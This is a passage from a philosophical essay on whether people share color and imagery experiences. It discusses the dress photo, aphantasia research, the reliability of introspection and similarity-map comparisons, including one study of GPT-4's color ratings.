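The same group then tested whether people disagree because the colors in both famous photographs lie roughly along a single line, which might give the visual system too little information to work out the lighting. If so, a wider range of colors should reduce disagreement. Hirano, Sawayama and colleagues (2026), in *How does the dimensionality of chromatic distribution affect individual differences*, used computer-generated cubes covered with colored tiles and found that people disagreed about as much when the tiles had many colors as when they had two, and least when they had only one.

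These results don't refute the idea that people disagree because they make different assumptions about lighting, since they might make different assumptions about purple or green light as well. But hours spent in daylight can hardly explain a disagreement between green and purple, so Wallisch's account is at best incomplete. The experiments also don't establish a difference in qualia, because the task encouraged people to name the color of the object itself, and two people can disagree about that even if the picture looks the same to both. There is some evidence that the dress does look different to different people. When other researchers asked people to adjust the color of a disc to match the cloth, those who called the cloth white chose lighter colors than those who called it blue.

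### Why one difference went unnoticed

Representationalists can easily account for the dress but have more trouble with unique green. People noticed within seconds that the dress looked different to different people, and psychologists had a plausible explanation within months. On the representationalist account, one person's experience represents white cloth in shade, the other's represents blue cloth in bright light, and the second person is right. Premise 2 of Block's argument is therefore false of the dress. The chip is harder for representationalists because it has no equivalent of the dress's shop label to settle whether it is pure green.

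The dress is the more troubling case for Ben's inference. A neighbor with eyes just like his could see the photograph quite differently, perhaps because of the lighting she is used to. So when Ben reasons that like causes have like effects, he has to compare her past with his, as well as their eyes and the light reaching them. Such ambiguous pictures are rare, and most scenes contain enough clues about the lighting for people to agree on the colors.

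Differences in unique green are smaller, but they may affect every green thing that people look at. People seldom discover them because they rarely need to find a green with no blue or yellow in it, and because the word "green" covers a wide range of shades. When couples argue about whether a turquoise jacket is blue or green, they usually conclude that they are just using the words differently. Often they may be right, but the jacket might also look greener to one of them than to the other.

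## Aphantasia and the reliability of reports about experience

Aphantasia is the reported absence of voluntary mental images. Ben and his friend Kate, for example, have both seen a turquoise jacket that is now in a wardrobe. Ben says he can still picture it, while Kate says she remembers what it looks like but sees nothing in her mind. Perhaps Ben has an experience that Kate lacks, or perhaps they have the same kind of memory and describe it in different words. They can't compare their memories side by side, as a couple who disagree about the jacket could look at it together. Whether to believe Kate's report therefore depends on how well people can describe their own experience.

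### Galton's breakfast table

In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), the scientist Francis Galton asked people to think of their breakfast table as they had sat down to it that morning. He asked how bright and sharp the picture in their mind was, and whether the toast, mustard and parsley had their natural colors. He began with scientists he knew, because he expected them to answer accurately. Most said they had no mental images and thought him fanciful for supposing that anyone did. One wrote that he could call his memory of a scene a mental image "only by a figure of speech". He said he did not see the scene, just as a man who is ready to recite lines of Sophocles does not see them.

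The people Galton met socially, by contrast, said they saw mental images distinctly and in full color. When he pretended not to believe them, they were surprised and described the images in more detail. Both groups had reasoned as Ben does in the everyday inference. The scientists had no images, so they took other people's talk of images for metaphor, while it had not occurred to the others that anyone could lack them.

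Galton then ranked the replies of 100 men by the vividness of their imagery. The man ranked first called his images "Brilliant, distinct, never blotchy", and the man ranked last wrote, "I recollect the breakfast table, but do not see it." The man ranked 89th described his images as dim, yet he could list the split herrings, the broiled chickens and the stiff pink flowers on the plates. Galton added that men with no images could become painters of the rank of Royal Academicians.

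Galton compared his method to putting men in order of height, which we can do without a ruler by standing them next to each other. But nobody can put two men's mental images next to each other, so Galton was ranking descriptions. He trusted them because replies from very different people were similar in style and mostly held up when he cross-examined the writers. That is some evidence of honesty, but a man who used "see" more strictly than his neighbors would hold up under cross-examination too. Galton's ranking could therefore have put two men with the same kind of imagery at opposite ends of the list, or put two men with very different images together because both wrote "fairly clear."

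### The vividness questionnaire

The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues introduced the word "aphantasia" in a 2015 paper. According to Scientific American, about 20,000 people have since contacted him about their own imagery. Researchers usually identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), which David Marks published in 1973. It asks people to form 16 mental images, such as one of a rising sun, and rate each from 1 to 5, so totals range from 16 to 80. A 1 means "No image at all, you only 'know' that you are thinking of the object", and a 5 means the image is as vivid as normal vision.

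Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, notes that researchers disagree about how low a score indicates aphantasia. Some look separately at people who score 16, the minimum, while others set a single limit at 23, 25 or 32. Someone who rated half of the images 3, "moderately clear and vivid", and the other half 1 would score 32 despite reporting images. Phillips puts the share of people with aphantasia at around 1% to 4%. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025) gives about 4%, and *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* (2025) gives 2% to 5%.

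People with aphantasia differ from one another. Many have visual dreams. In a large survey that Phillips cites, about 30% lacked only visual imagery, while about 24% reported no imagery of any kind, so they could not imagine a tune or the smell of coffee either.

The questionnaire has the same weakness as Galton's ranking. Schwarzkopf, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Vividness of mental imagery* that people can judge how vivid an image is only by comparing it with their own other experiences. A woman who sees her images against her closed eyelids, as she sees her dreams, will probably rate how intense they look. A man who has only ever seen black with his eyes shut may rate how detailed the picture "in his mind" is, or he may decide that he doesn't literally see anything and choose the lowest rating, though he has a picture of some sort.

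Their surveys suggest that this confusion is common. In the second survey, more than half of the people who rated their image of a beach as clear reported seeing little or nothing when asked how strongly they saw an apple with their eyes shut.

A less direct question may work better. In the first survey, the researchers asked people to think of a banana and then asked whether it had black spots. Of 18 people who said they thought of objects as lists of facts, eight replied that the question made no sense. People who reported images gave that answer much less often. Respondents do not have to decide what "vivid" means to answer this question, but those who had just described their thoughts as lists of facts may have wanted to be consistent.

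### Schwitzgebel's case against introspection

Even if everyone used words in the same way, people might still be wrong about their own experience. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that they often are, even when they reflect calmly on their current experience. He denies that we are good at describing qualia, but not that they exist.

His best example is peripheral vision. The eye picks up fine detail only within one or two degrees of the center of gaze, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Yet most people he asks believe they see a fairly large area clearly at once, perhaps a square foot of the desk in front of them. Anyone can check this by staring straight ahead and slowly bringing a playing card in from the side. Most people can't tell a jack from a queen until the card is almost in the center.

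Schwitzgebel grants that poor eyesight at the edges of the visual field doesn't prove that visual experience is blurry there, because the brain might fill in the detail. He relies more on what happens when people practice attending to things they aren't looking at directly. Most of them conclude that the clear area of their visual experience is tiny and that they were wrong about it before. Since the two judgments conflict, introspection must have produced at least one wrong answer.

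He also describes denying that he is angry about having to wash the dishes when his wife can see the anger in his face. He suspects that we are so confident about our experience because nobody catches our mistakes. If we misjudge the width of a doorway, we bump into the frame, but nothing comparable happens when we misjudge the width of the area we see clearly.

Another of Schwitzgebel's examples is less convincing as evidence of error. At a seminar in 2002, 17 philosophers voted that thinking has an experiential character of its own, beyond images and feelings, and eight disagreed. He infers that some of them were badly mistaken about their own minds, but this follows only if their minds were much alike. By the same reasoning, someone who polled Galton's scientists and Galton's dinner companions would have concluded that one group was wrong about its mental images.

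Schwitzgebel recognizes this gap and tries to close it. Human feet and livers vary, he says, but they all have the same basic design, and he sees little reason to expect experience to vary much more. It would be strange if two people with similar bodies and behavior had experiences as different as those of two species. But he adds that the case would be different if people who reported different experiences also differed in their physiology or test performance.

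### Training people or asking better questions

One reply to Schwitzgebel is that he has criticized only one kind of introspection. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, distinguish being aware of an experience from being aware that it is of a certain sort. Similarly, a walker may see a chaffinch without recognizing it as one. They argue that the usual evidence of unreliability counts only against judgments about what sort of experience one is having. They may be right, but this doesn't help much with Kate, because when she tells Ben that she has no images, she is already classifying her experience.

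Another reply is that introspection is a skill. Around 1900, psychologists such as Edward Titchener trained their observers at length because they too distrusted untrained ones. *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception* (2021) argues that their worries also apply to philosophers who appeal to introspection today, and that those philosophers have ignored them. Schwitzgebel likes the idea of training but finds no solid scientific evidence that it would prevent most errors. Training may also teach people to give the descriptions their trainer expects.

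The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to reduce that risk by asking about single moments. His participants carry a beeper that sounds at random, note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and later go through their notes with an interviewer. "Was there a picture at that moment?" is easier to answer than "Do you think in pictures?", because people don't have to generalize about their whole lives. But narrow questions can't show whether two people mean the same thing by "picture". Researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the word to find that out.

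### Images that affect what people see next

If someone wears colored glasses so that one eye sees red horizontal stripes and the other sees blue vertical ones, they usually see one set of stripes at a time, which psychologists call binocular rivalry. Most people are somewhat more likely to see the red stripes first if they have just spent a few seconds imagining them. Researchers can measure this effect without asking people how vivid their images were, by counting how often they see the pattern they were told to imagine. A score of 50% means that imagining had no effect.

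When each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see one picture at a time, and imagining one beforehand makes them more likely to see it first. *The blind mind* (Keogh and Pearson, 2018) found almost no such effect in 15 people who said they had aphantasia, and their later paper, *Revisiting the blind mind*, reported the same for more than 50. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia*, which used smaller groups, reported scores of 61.3% for people with ordinary imagery and 52.6% for aphantasics.

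Participants have to say which stripes they saw, so those who believe they have mental imagery might be biased toward reporting the pattern they expected. In *Why indecisive trials matter*, Monzel, Scholz and colleagues (2025) used data that help rule this out. On trials where both eyes were shown the same color, participants were not biased toward reporting the color they had imagined.

*Neurodiversity in mental simulation* (Welker, Pető-Plaszkó and colleagues, 2025) used eye movements instead of verbal answers. The researchers showed one eye stripes moving one way and the other eye stripes moving the opposite way, and tracked people's eye movements, which follow whichever stripes the person sees. After imagining stripes that moved in one direction, people with very vivid imagery followed that direction 66% of the time and people with ordinary imagery 55%. The 22 people with weak imagery,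 not all of them aphantasic, did so 49% of the time. But when the researchers told these 22 to think about the direction without picturing anything, they followed it 57% of the time.

A rivalry effect therefore doesn't prove that someone has formed an image, because a thought can also produce one. But picturing the stripes affected everyone except the people with weak imagery, which is hard to explain if they differed from the rest only in how they describe their minds. The group was small and the effect of thinking was only just significant, so the study needs to be repeated.

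The test is much worse at comparing individuals. Monzel and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.29 between rivalry scores and self-reported imagery, so one accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. The score is the share of trials on which people see the pattern they imagined. Monzel and colleagues improved it a little by counting trials on which people saw a mixture of the two patterns as half a match, instead of discarding them. In their own sample of 38 aphantasics and 73 other people, this raised the share of variation explained from about 6% to about 9%.

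Bouyer, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Objective priming from pre-imagining inputs before binocular rivalry presentations*, used a version of the binocular rivalry task in which people had to detect a probe hidden in the stripes. Imagining the stripes beforehand did not help people who reported vivid imagery more than it helped others. But it helped each person more on trials when their image was more vivid than usual for them. We would expect this if people can tell when their own images are stronger or weaker, but each has their own standard for what counts as vivid. It would also happen if imagery affected some people's vision more than others' for reasons unrelated to vividness.

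### Imagined brightness and the pupil

Pupils also respond to imagined brightness, so they offer another test of imagery. In *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia* (2022), Kay, Keogh and colleagues showed people bright or dark triangles, waited eight seconds for any afterimage to fade, and then asked them to imagine the triangles. The pupils of 42 people with imagery were larger when they imagined dark triangles than when they imagined bright ones. The pupils of 18 aphantasics showed no detectable difference, though they reacted normally to the real triangles. Unlike the pupil study of synesthetes, this one found a significant difference when it compared the groups directly.

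Aphantasics' pupils widened more when they had to imagine four triangles instead of one. This is a sign of effort, which counts against the objection that aphantasics don't try because they think they will fail. Phillips adds that aphantasics hardly sweat when they read frightening stories, although frightening pictures make them sweat normally. The researchers in that study checked that everyone had understood the stories, and most readers picture what they read without having to try.

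The pupil study has limits too. Kay and colleagues accepted aphantasics only if they had also scored low on the rivalry test, so we can't tell how many people who deny having images would have shown a normal pupil response. Four of the 42 people with imagery showed no pupil effect in the expected direction, and seven of the 18 aphantasics showed one with a single triangle, so Ben could not use the test to find out whether Kate in particular has images. The results also repeat the pattern Bouyer and colleagues found. People's pupils responded more on trials where they rated their image as more vivid, but *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia* found no significant correlation between pupil responses and questionnaire scores among people with imagery.

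Schwarzkopf and colleagues think all these tests are somewhat circular, because researchers trust them for agreeing with people's reports, so the tests can't be more objective than the reports. This seems too pessimistic. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later used thermometers to correct that sense. Among people with imagery, those with larger pupil effects also tended to have larger rivalry effects (a correlation of 0.62 with a single triangle). Neither measure depends on what a person means by "vivid", so their agreement is evidence that both measure something real.

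### Brain activity without reported images

Aphantasics do surprisingly well on tasks that seem to require mental images. They can judge whether two drawings show the same shape from different angles, a task most people say they do by turning one shape in their mind. In an experiment Phillips describes, people saw a striped patch for a quarter of a second and had to report its tilt nine seconds later. The researchers designed the task to leave no time to put the tilt into words, yet aphantasics did as well as everyone else.

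If imagining red stripes makes Ben more likely to see red stripes but has no such effect on Kate, their mental states differ in functional role. So although Ben and Kate could perform alike while having different experiences, they would not be the counterexample to functionalism that its opponents might hope for.

Brain scans make Kate's report look more doubtful. *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of activity in the visual cortex while people tried to imagine things. A computer program could use the recordings to identify what they were trying to imagine with better than chance accuracy, for aphantasics as well as for others. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (2024) reported that researchers could reconstruct remembered images equally well from the brain activity of people with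 strong and weak imagery.

*Mind blindness decoded* (2025), a statement from UNSW, which was involved in Chang's study, says that aphantasics produce images that remain unconscious. If so, Kate is right that she experiences nothing, and an unconscious image could help her with the shape-rotation task. The philosopher Bence Nanay had already proposed that some aphantasics have unconscious imagery. But an unconscious image should still affect what Kate sees in the rivalry test, and aphantasics show almost no effect there. Nanay replies that their voluntary imagery doesn't bias rivalry, but, as Phillips says, he doesn't explain why it wouldn't.

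Alternatively, Kate may have conscious images and be wrong to deny it. The scans can't exclude this, because they show what information is in her visual cortex, not whether she is aware of it. Some aphantasics probably overlook weak images. In one survey, 30% of those with the lowest possible VVIQ score said, when asked, that they had occasional brief flashes of imagery. As a general explanation, however, mistaken reporting accounts for the rivalry results no better than unconscious imagery does, and for the pupil results less well. People with ordinary imagery show both effects, so it would be odd if aphantasics had ordinary images and showed neither.

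Both explanations assume that the program had detected images. Scholz, Monzel and Liu dispute this in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*. In people with imagery, a program trained to recognize what they are seeing can also recognize what they are imagining, because seeing and imagining produce similar brain activity. This didn't work for Chang's aphantasics. Their activity also occurred on both sides of the brain, whereas other people's was mainly on one side. Information in the visual cortex also doesn't have to be visual. When blindfolded people listen to sounds, a program can tell what kind of sound they are hearing from activity in their visual cortex, but nobody takes this as proof that they are picturing it.

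Scholz and his colleagues have the stronger argument. Chang's scans show that aphantasics' brains hold some information about what they are trying to imagine, but in a different form from the one that accompanies seeing. This fits Kate's report that she knows what the jacket looks like but doesn't see it.

Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, suggests that Kate may have spatial imagery. He distinguishes images of how things look, including their colors and textures, from spatial images of where things are and how they are arranged. Some people with brain damage lose one kind and keep the other. Rotating a shape in the mind may need only spatial imagery, which the questionnaire hardly covers. The aphantasics in Keogh and Pearson's first study rated their spatial imagery above average. One of Galton's correspondents denied seeing anything but said that his mind could "roam over the whole"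 of a remembered scene. On this view, Kate is right that she can't picture the jacket, but it may be too strong to say that she has "no imagery".

### Reports of little or no inner speech

People also differ in what they report about an inner voice. In the second survey by Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 28% said they mostly thought with an inner voice and without pictures, while 9% said they thought in words but without an inner voice. It is not obvious what thinking in words without a voice would be like, and Schwitzgebel admits that he is often unsure whether a thought of his own is in inner speech. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan reported in 2024 that people who said they had little inner speech were worse at remembering words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhyme. The reports therefore seem to reflect a real difference between people. But someone could be bad at rhymes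 because the sounds of words come to mind less accurately, and still hear an inner voice. The case for a difference in experience is therefore weaker than it is for aphantasia, where several involuntary responses support the reports.

### When a reported difference is good evidence

Kate's statement that she has no mental images is evidence that her experience differs from Ben's only to the extent that she would be less likely to say it if her experience were like his. On its own, the statement is fairly weak evidence, because she might just have a stricter idea of what counts as seeing something.

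A person's report that she has no mental imagery is much stronger evidence if she can compare imagery with another part of her experience. Phillips says that he hears tunes vividly in his mind but that nothing similar happens with pictures. If he denied having images only because he uses words strictly, he would presumably deny hearing tunes too. A comparison over time can be just as good. A man known as M.X., who lost his imagery as an adult, said, "I can remember visual details, but I can't see them". He could still be misremembering what his images were like, but he can't have just learned the words differently from other people, since he once used them to describe his own images.

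Synesthetes can also make such comparisons, but two people who disagree about pure green can't, because neither has experienced color as the other does.

Tests such as rivalry and pupil size give Ben a reason to believe people like Kate without relying on their choice of words. They measure the differences in physiology and performance that Schwitzgebel said would matter. The tests support reports about whether someone has images at all, which are much easier to get right than reports about how wide one's clear area of vision is or what thinking feels like. They therefore don't show that introspection is reliable in general. If Kate had scored 50 on the questionnaire and Ben 60, neither the scores nor the tests would give him much reason to think that his images were more vivid than hers.

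## Comparing color experience by its structure

Ben's and Kate's vividness scores are hard to compare because each of them rates images against other experiences of their own. People also compare only their own experiences when they rate how alike two colors look, but these ratings can be compared between people. If Ben and Kate both say that orange looks more like red than like blue, they agree about how their colors are related, even though neither has experienced the other's orange. With enough of these judgments, researchers can estimate each person's similarity structure, the pattern of likeness and difference among that person's experiences, and then check whether two people's patterns match.

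Vision scientists have mapped such patterns for decades. Jordan and colleagues used maps of painted discs to look for women whose colors have an extra dimension. But researchers who compare two people's maps have usually assumed that the red patch on one corresponds to the red patch on the other. Ben wants to know whether it does. A group in Japan and Australia has developed a way to compare maps without making that assumption.

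### From ratings to a map

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used online ratings from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 color-blind people. On each trial, two colored circles appeared for a quarter of a second, and the participant rated how different they looked, typically from 0 for most similar to 7 for most different. The 93 colors make 4,371 possible pairs, counting each color paired with itself. That was too many for one person to rate in a 40-minute session, so each participant with typical color vision rated a random 162 pairs and each color-blind participant rated 81.

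Everyone rated their pairs twice, and the researchers dropped people whose two sets of answers did not agree well. They also checked for color blindness by asking people to read numbers hidden among colored dots. Color-blind people can read some of these numbers, which helped catch anyone pretending to be color-blind.

The researchers then pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time. A computer program represented the 93 colors as points in a 20-dimensional space and moved the points until the distances between them matched the ratings as closely as possible, minimizing the squared differences plus a penalty for using more dimensions than needed. The resulting map reduces the effect of careless answers and provides estimates for pairs that few people rated.

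### Matching two maps without labels

To compare two groups, the researchers remove the color labels from both maps, leaving two clouds of 93 points and only the distances within each cloud. The program then searches for the pairing of points that best preserves those distances. If point i in the first cloud is paired with point k in the second, and j with l, then i and j should be about as far apart as k and l.

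The method is called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, and the quantity it minimizes is

∑ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

added up over every choice of i, j, k and l. Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colors i and j on the first map, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between k and l on the second. Γᵢₖ is the weight that the program gives to matching i with k. Each color has the same total weight, 1/93, which the program can put on one partner or split among several. A pairing therefore scores badly if it puts a lot of weight on matches that turn short distances into long ones, or long ones into short ones.

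The program can get stuck on a pairing that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would be better. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran it 200 times from random starting points and kept the pairing with the lowest score. They then put the labels back and counted how many colors were best matched to their own counterpart.

Four colors are enough to see when this would reveal an inversion. Suppose that Carl, whose red and green are swapped, sees lemons and cornflowers as Ben does. Suppose also that the blue of the cornflower is more like Ben's green than like his red. They might rate the differences as follows:

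| Pair | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato and lemon | 5 | 5 |
| Cucumber and lemon | 5 | 5 |
| Cucumber and cornflower | 4 | 6 |
| Tomato and cornflower | 6 | 4 |
| Tomato and cucumber | 7 | 7 |
| Lemon and cornflower | 7 | 7 |

If the program pairs each thing with itself, two of the six distances are wrong by 2, and the score is 1. If it pairs Ben's tomato with Carl's cucumber and Ben's cucumber with Carl's tomato, every distance matches and the score is 0. No other pairing scores as low, so the researchers would discover the inversion when they put the labels back. The method tests for inverted spectra by using the same asymmetry of color space that philosophers have raised as an objection to them.

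Now suppose that blue is 5 from both red and green. The four colors then form a square, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue, and Carl's ratings are identical to Ben's. Eight pairings score 0, because a square can be turned or flipped onto itself in eight ways. One pairs each thing with itself, and another swaps the tomato and the cucumber. The program has no basis for choosing among the eight, and more ratings of the same four colors would not help.

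### How well the maps matched

Kawakita and colleagues drew pairs of groups at random, 20 times for each kind of comparison, and averaged the results:

| Groups compared | Best match was the same color | Same color was among the five best matches |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 94% |
| Color-blind and color-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical and color-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

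Some of the 93 colors are so alike that the program could easily confuse them, which may help explain why it matched only 51% correctly. The right color was nearly always among its five best candidates. If the colors' structure were as symmetrical as the square's, the program would often have matched reds with greens.

The typical and color-blind groups did slightly different versions of the task, with different rating scales, but this probably does not explain why their maps did not match. The reddish and greenish colors were close together on the color-blind map and far apart on the typical one. Because this difference was predictable, the comparison is more useful as a check on the method than as a discovery about color blindness.

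Two maps can also fail to match without being very different. When the researchers kept the labels and compared one typical group with one color-blind group, the distances on the two maps had a fairly high correlation of 0.66. In their simulations, pairs of maps with correlations of about 0.7 sometimes matched almost perfectly and sometimes no better than chance. So the method can detect that two structures differ somewhere, but the percentage of matches is a poor measure of how much.

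### What averages can hide

All these results compare group averages, so they are only weak evidence about whether Kate's colors are like Ben's. Two large random samples from the same population tend to have similar averages even if the people in them vary a great deal.

The example with Carl shows how this could happen. His and Ben's ratings average 5 for the cornflower paired with either the cucumber or the tomato. If half the population were like Carl, the average map would be symmetrical, and the program would often swap reds and greens. The good matches are some evidence against that. But if one person in ten were like Carl, each group would contain a few such people, the average map would still be lopsided, and the groups would still match.

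Masafumi Oizumi, who co-wrote the study, acknowledged this limit in a University of Tokyo statement, saying "we could not say anything about individual differences." He and his colleagues plan to collect complete sets of ratings from individuals. They estimate that each person would need to make more than 4,000 ratings, which would take about eight hours at the pace of the 2025 study. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, a theoretical paper, predicts that individual structures will have the same overall shape because people share the physiology that produces it.

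People's maps may still differ in detail. Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, asked people to compare 58 colors in sets of three and drew a separate three-dimensional map for each participant. A participant's own map predicted that person's set-aside judgments better than other participants' maps did, so the differences were not just noise. The maps fell into two clusters, one with more distinct categories of color and the other with a more continuous range.

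If similarity judgments are a good guide to experience, the people in these two clusters see colors somewhat differently. Green might look more sharply separate from blue to someone in the first cluster. But the judgments could also differ because some people paid more attention to color names when deciding which colors were alike. The same doubt applies to people's choices of pure green.

### Children who are still learning color words

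Typical adults might give similar ratings because they have learned the same color words. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (2024) considers how language and the structure of experience might influence each other. Testing young children is a useful check on this explanation because they are still learning to use color words as adults do.

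Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study by Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues, who tested Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults. The participants saw pairs drawn from nine colors and rated each pair on a four-point scale from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". A touch-panel version required very little language, but only about half of the three-year-olds finished it and gave reliable answers. The structure of the children's ratings was close to the adults' at every age and in both countries. This surprised Moriguchi because children's understanding of color names changes so much over those years.

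His group also reported that ratings of some pairs shifted gradually with age. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argue that these shifts could result from careless answers. They simulated children by adding errors to adults' ratings. Twenty percent of the answers were random for a simulated three-year-old, falling to 5% for a twelve-year-old. The younger simulated children's other ratings also varied more. The simulated children showed the same age differences as the real ones.

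The scale has only four points, so if adults rate a pair such as red and blue near one end, errors will mostly move the ratings toward the middle. Younger children make more errors, so their average rating is nearer the middle even if the colors look just as different to them. The objection seems right, but it supports Moriguchi's main conclusion because it removes evidence that children differ from adults.

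Bosten and Franklin also doubt that the study reveals anything about qualia. Models of the early signals in color vision explain such maps well, and a change at any stage from the cones to the cortex could alter the ratings. Similarity tasks therefore cannot isolate whatever is specific to experience.

This is a good reason not to call the maps direct pictures of qualia. Children and adults might give similar ratings mainly because their eyes are alike, and any differences in later visual processing might leave the pattern of ratings unchanged. But the ratings can be evidence about experience. How a tomato looks depends partly on early visual signals, and if a child rated red and green as nearly identical, we would have good reason to think that tomatoes looked different to her than to most people.

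### Predicting colors from other people's brains

If color space were symmetrical, even perfect similarity ratings could not reveal an inversion. Brain activity might reveal one, because two people could give identical ratings even though seeing the same tomato put their brains into different states.

Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels studied how similar the brain's responses to color are from person to person. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports that they scanned 15 people. The participants saw expanding rings in red, green and yellow, each at two levels of brightness, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*. Because brains differ in shape and layout, the researchers first matched corresponding parts of different brains. They used only responses to black-and-white patterns at different places in the visual field,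 to keep color information out of the matching.

Researchers trained a program on some participants' brain responses to color and tested whether it could identify the colors another person was seeing. The University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025) reports that it could, reliably. Even the small differences between responses to different colors were similar across brains.

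This evidence differs from a match between maps because it concerns the state each color produces as well as the relations among those states. If a tomato put Carl's brain into the state a cucumber produces in Ben's, a program trained on Ben should predict green when Carl looks at the tomato. A sample of 15 is much too small to rule out rare inversions, but the result supports Ben's assumption that other people's brains respond to colors much as his does.

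Bartels cautions that the findings cannot show how it feels to see red. The scanner also measures the combined activity of many neurons, so it could miss differences that matter to experience. Still, if similar causes have similar effects, greater similarity between brains makes similar experiences more likely. Brain similarity may even be better evidence than matching similarity ratings, because very different systems could produce the same ratings.

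### GPT-4's map of the colors

One such system is GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) had it rate the similarity of the same 93 colors. GPT-4 received only the codes that web designers use for colors, such as #FF0000 for pure red, rather than patches of color. Its map matched the typical participants' map on 91.4% of the colors.

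An older model, GPT-3.5, matched on only 11.8%. The researchers also used distances between colors in RGB and LAB, two standard ways of specifying colors by three numbers, as ratings. These matched on 5.4% and 4.3% respectively, so GPT-4 was probably not just calculating its answers from one of them. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images did nearly as well when shown actual color patches.

The researchers got the 91.4% by comparing GPT-4 with the average of all the typical participants, while the human groups that matched on 51% had only 128 members each and therefore noisier maps. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 is more like people than people are like one another.

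Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They do not conclude that language models are conscious or have the same qualia as people. GPT-4 may have learned the structure from the vast amount people have written about colors, without seeing anything.

If GPT-4 has no experiences, then a system can produce the right ratings without having color experiences. This is less of a problem for Ben, because he already has good reason to think that Kate has experiences. He wants to know whether her colors could have the same structure as his and yet look different, and GPT-4's ratings don't answer that question.

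The necessary condition has a problem too. If every color looks to Kate exactly as it looks to Ben, her orange must resemble her red as closely as his orange resembles his red. But her ratings might still differ from his, perhaps because she gives more weight to lightness when she judges how alike two colors are. A difference in ratings is therefore evidence of a difference in experience, but not proof.

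### Structuralism about qualia

*New Scientist* described work by Oizumi, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues as "the strongest evidence yet" that people have the same subjective experiences of color, a description the philosopher Keith Allen quotes in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. Inferring shared experience from shared structure requires a further premise. Structuralism about qualia is the view that an experience's character consists entirely of its relations to other experiences. On this view, red is whatever is close to orange, further from yellow, very different from green, and so on for all its other relations. If structuralism is true, two people whose color experiences have the same complete structure also have the same experiences.

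The view is attractive because it implies that people could in principle know all about a color they had never seen, such as Fred's red₁. It also explains how Ben could learn what Kate's colors are like from what she says about them. Shoemaker held that the brain determines which quale each experience has, whereas structuralists hold that the relations alone determine this.

Allen objects that a single difference in a structure changes relations throughout it, so on a strict structuralist view, if Kate sees red differently from Ben, she must see every other color differently too. For example, a man who confuses red and green may have no trouble with blue and yellow. But his blue isn't related to his red as Ben's blue is to Ben's red, so on this view it can't be the same blue. If people's maps differ as Zimnicki and Rogers found, perhaps no two people share even one color experience, although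 structuralism makes it easy in principle for them to do so.

Structuralists can soften this by allowing that experiences can be more or less alike. The color-blind man's blue would then be very similar to Ben's, because most of its relations are the same. This reply seems reasonable, but it means giving up the simple claim that matching maps show that people see the *same* colors, and researchers would have to say how close a match is close enough.

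The main objection to structuralism is that relations seem to need something to relate. Suppose a creature's only colors are the four in the symmetrical square. Its red is at a distance of 5 from two of the other colors and 7 from the third, and so is its green. If a color's character consists only of its relations, the creature's red and green have the same character, even though it can see at a glance that a tomato and a cucumber differ in color.

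A structuralist can answer that this difference is itself a relation. The two ends of a plain stick are different, although everything true of one is also true of the other. But this answer explains only why the creature has two color experiences rather than one. It doesn't explain what either experience is like, which the creature would seem to know whenever it looked at a tomato.

Human colors are not so symmetrical, and Kawakita and colleagues suggest that adding more relations would pick out each experience more precisely. For instance, people could compare colors with musical notes as well as with other colors. Some relations don't fit on a map of distances. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but someone may judge that one color is more like a second than the second is like the first. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* suggests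 using arrows, which can represent this difference between directions.

With enough relations to other color experiences, perhaps only one human experience would fit the description of red. But a description can identify something without telling us everything about it. If only one guest at a dinner is sitting between two doctors, that description identifies her but leaves out most facts about her. Structuralists need an argument that the description of red leaves nothing out. Similarity ratings can't provide one, because people who reject structuralism expect the same ratings.

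The ratings are useful even to people who reject structuralism. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) combines them with integrated information theory, which identifies each experience with a structure of causes and effects within the system that has it. On this theory, red has a character of its own, and it resembles orange because the two structures are similar. Researchers could test a proposed structure for each color by checking whether the similarities between the structures match people's ratings of the colors. The ratings would then be evidence about what red is like, but two people could give identical ratings and still have different experiences if their structures differed.

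## Which arguments from qualia need shared experience

Two people whose color ratings match may still differ in experience, and the evidence from synesthesia and aphantasia suggests that people with similar eyes and a common language sometimes do. How much this matters to an argument from qualia depends on what the argument assumes about other people. Some of these arguments would work even if no two people had ever had the same experience, while others fail if two people experience red differently.

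### Zombies and the explanatory gap

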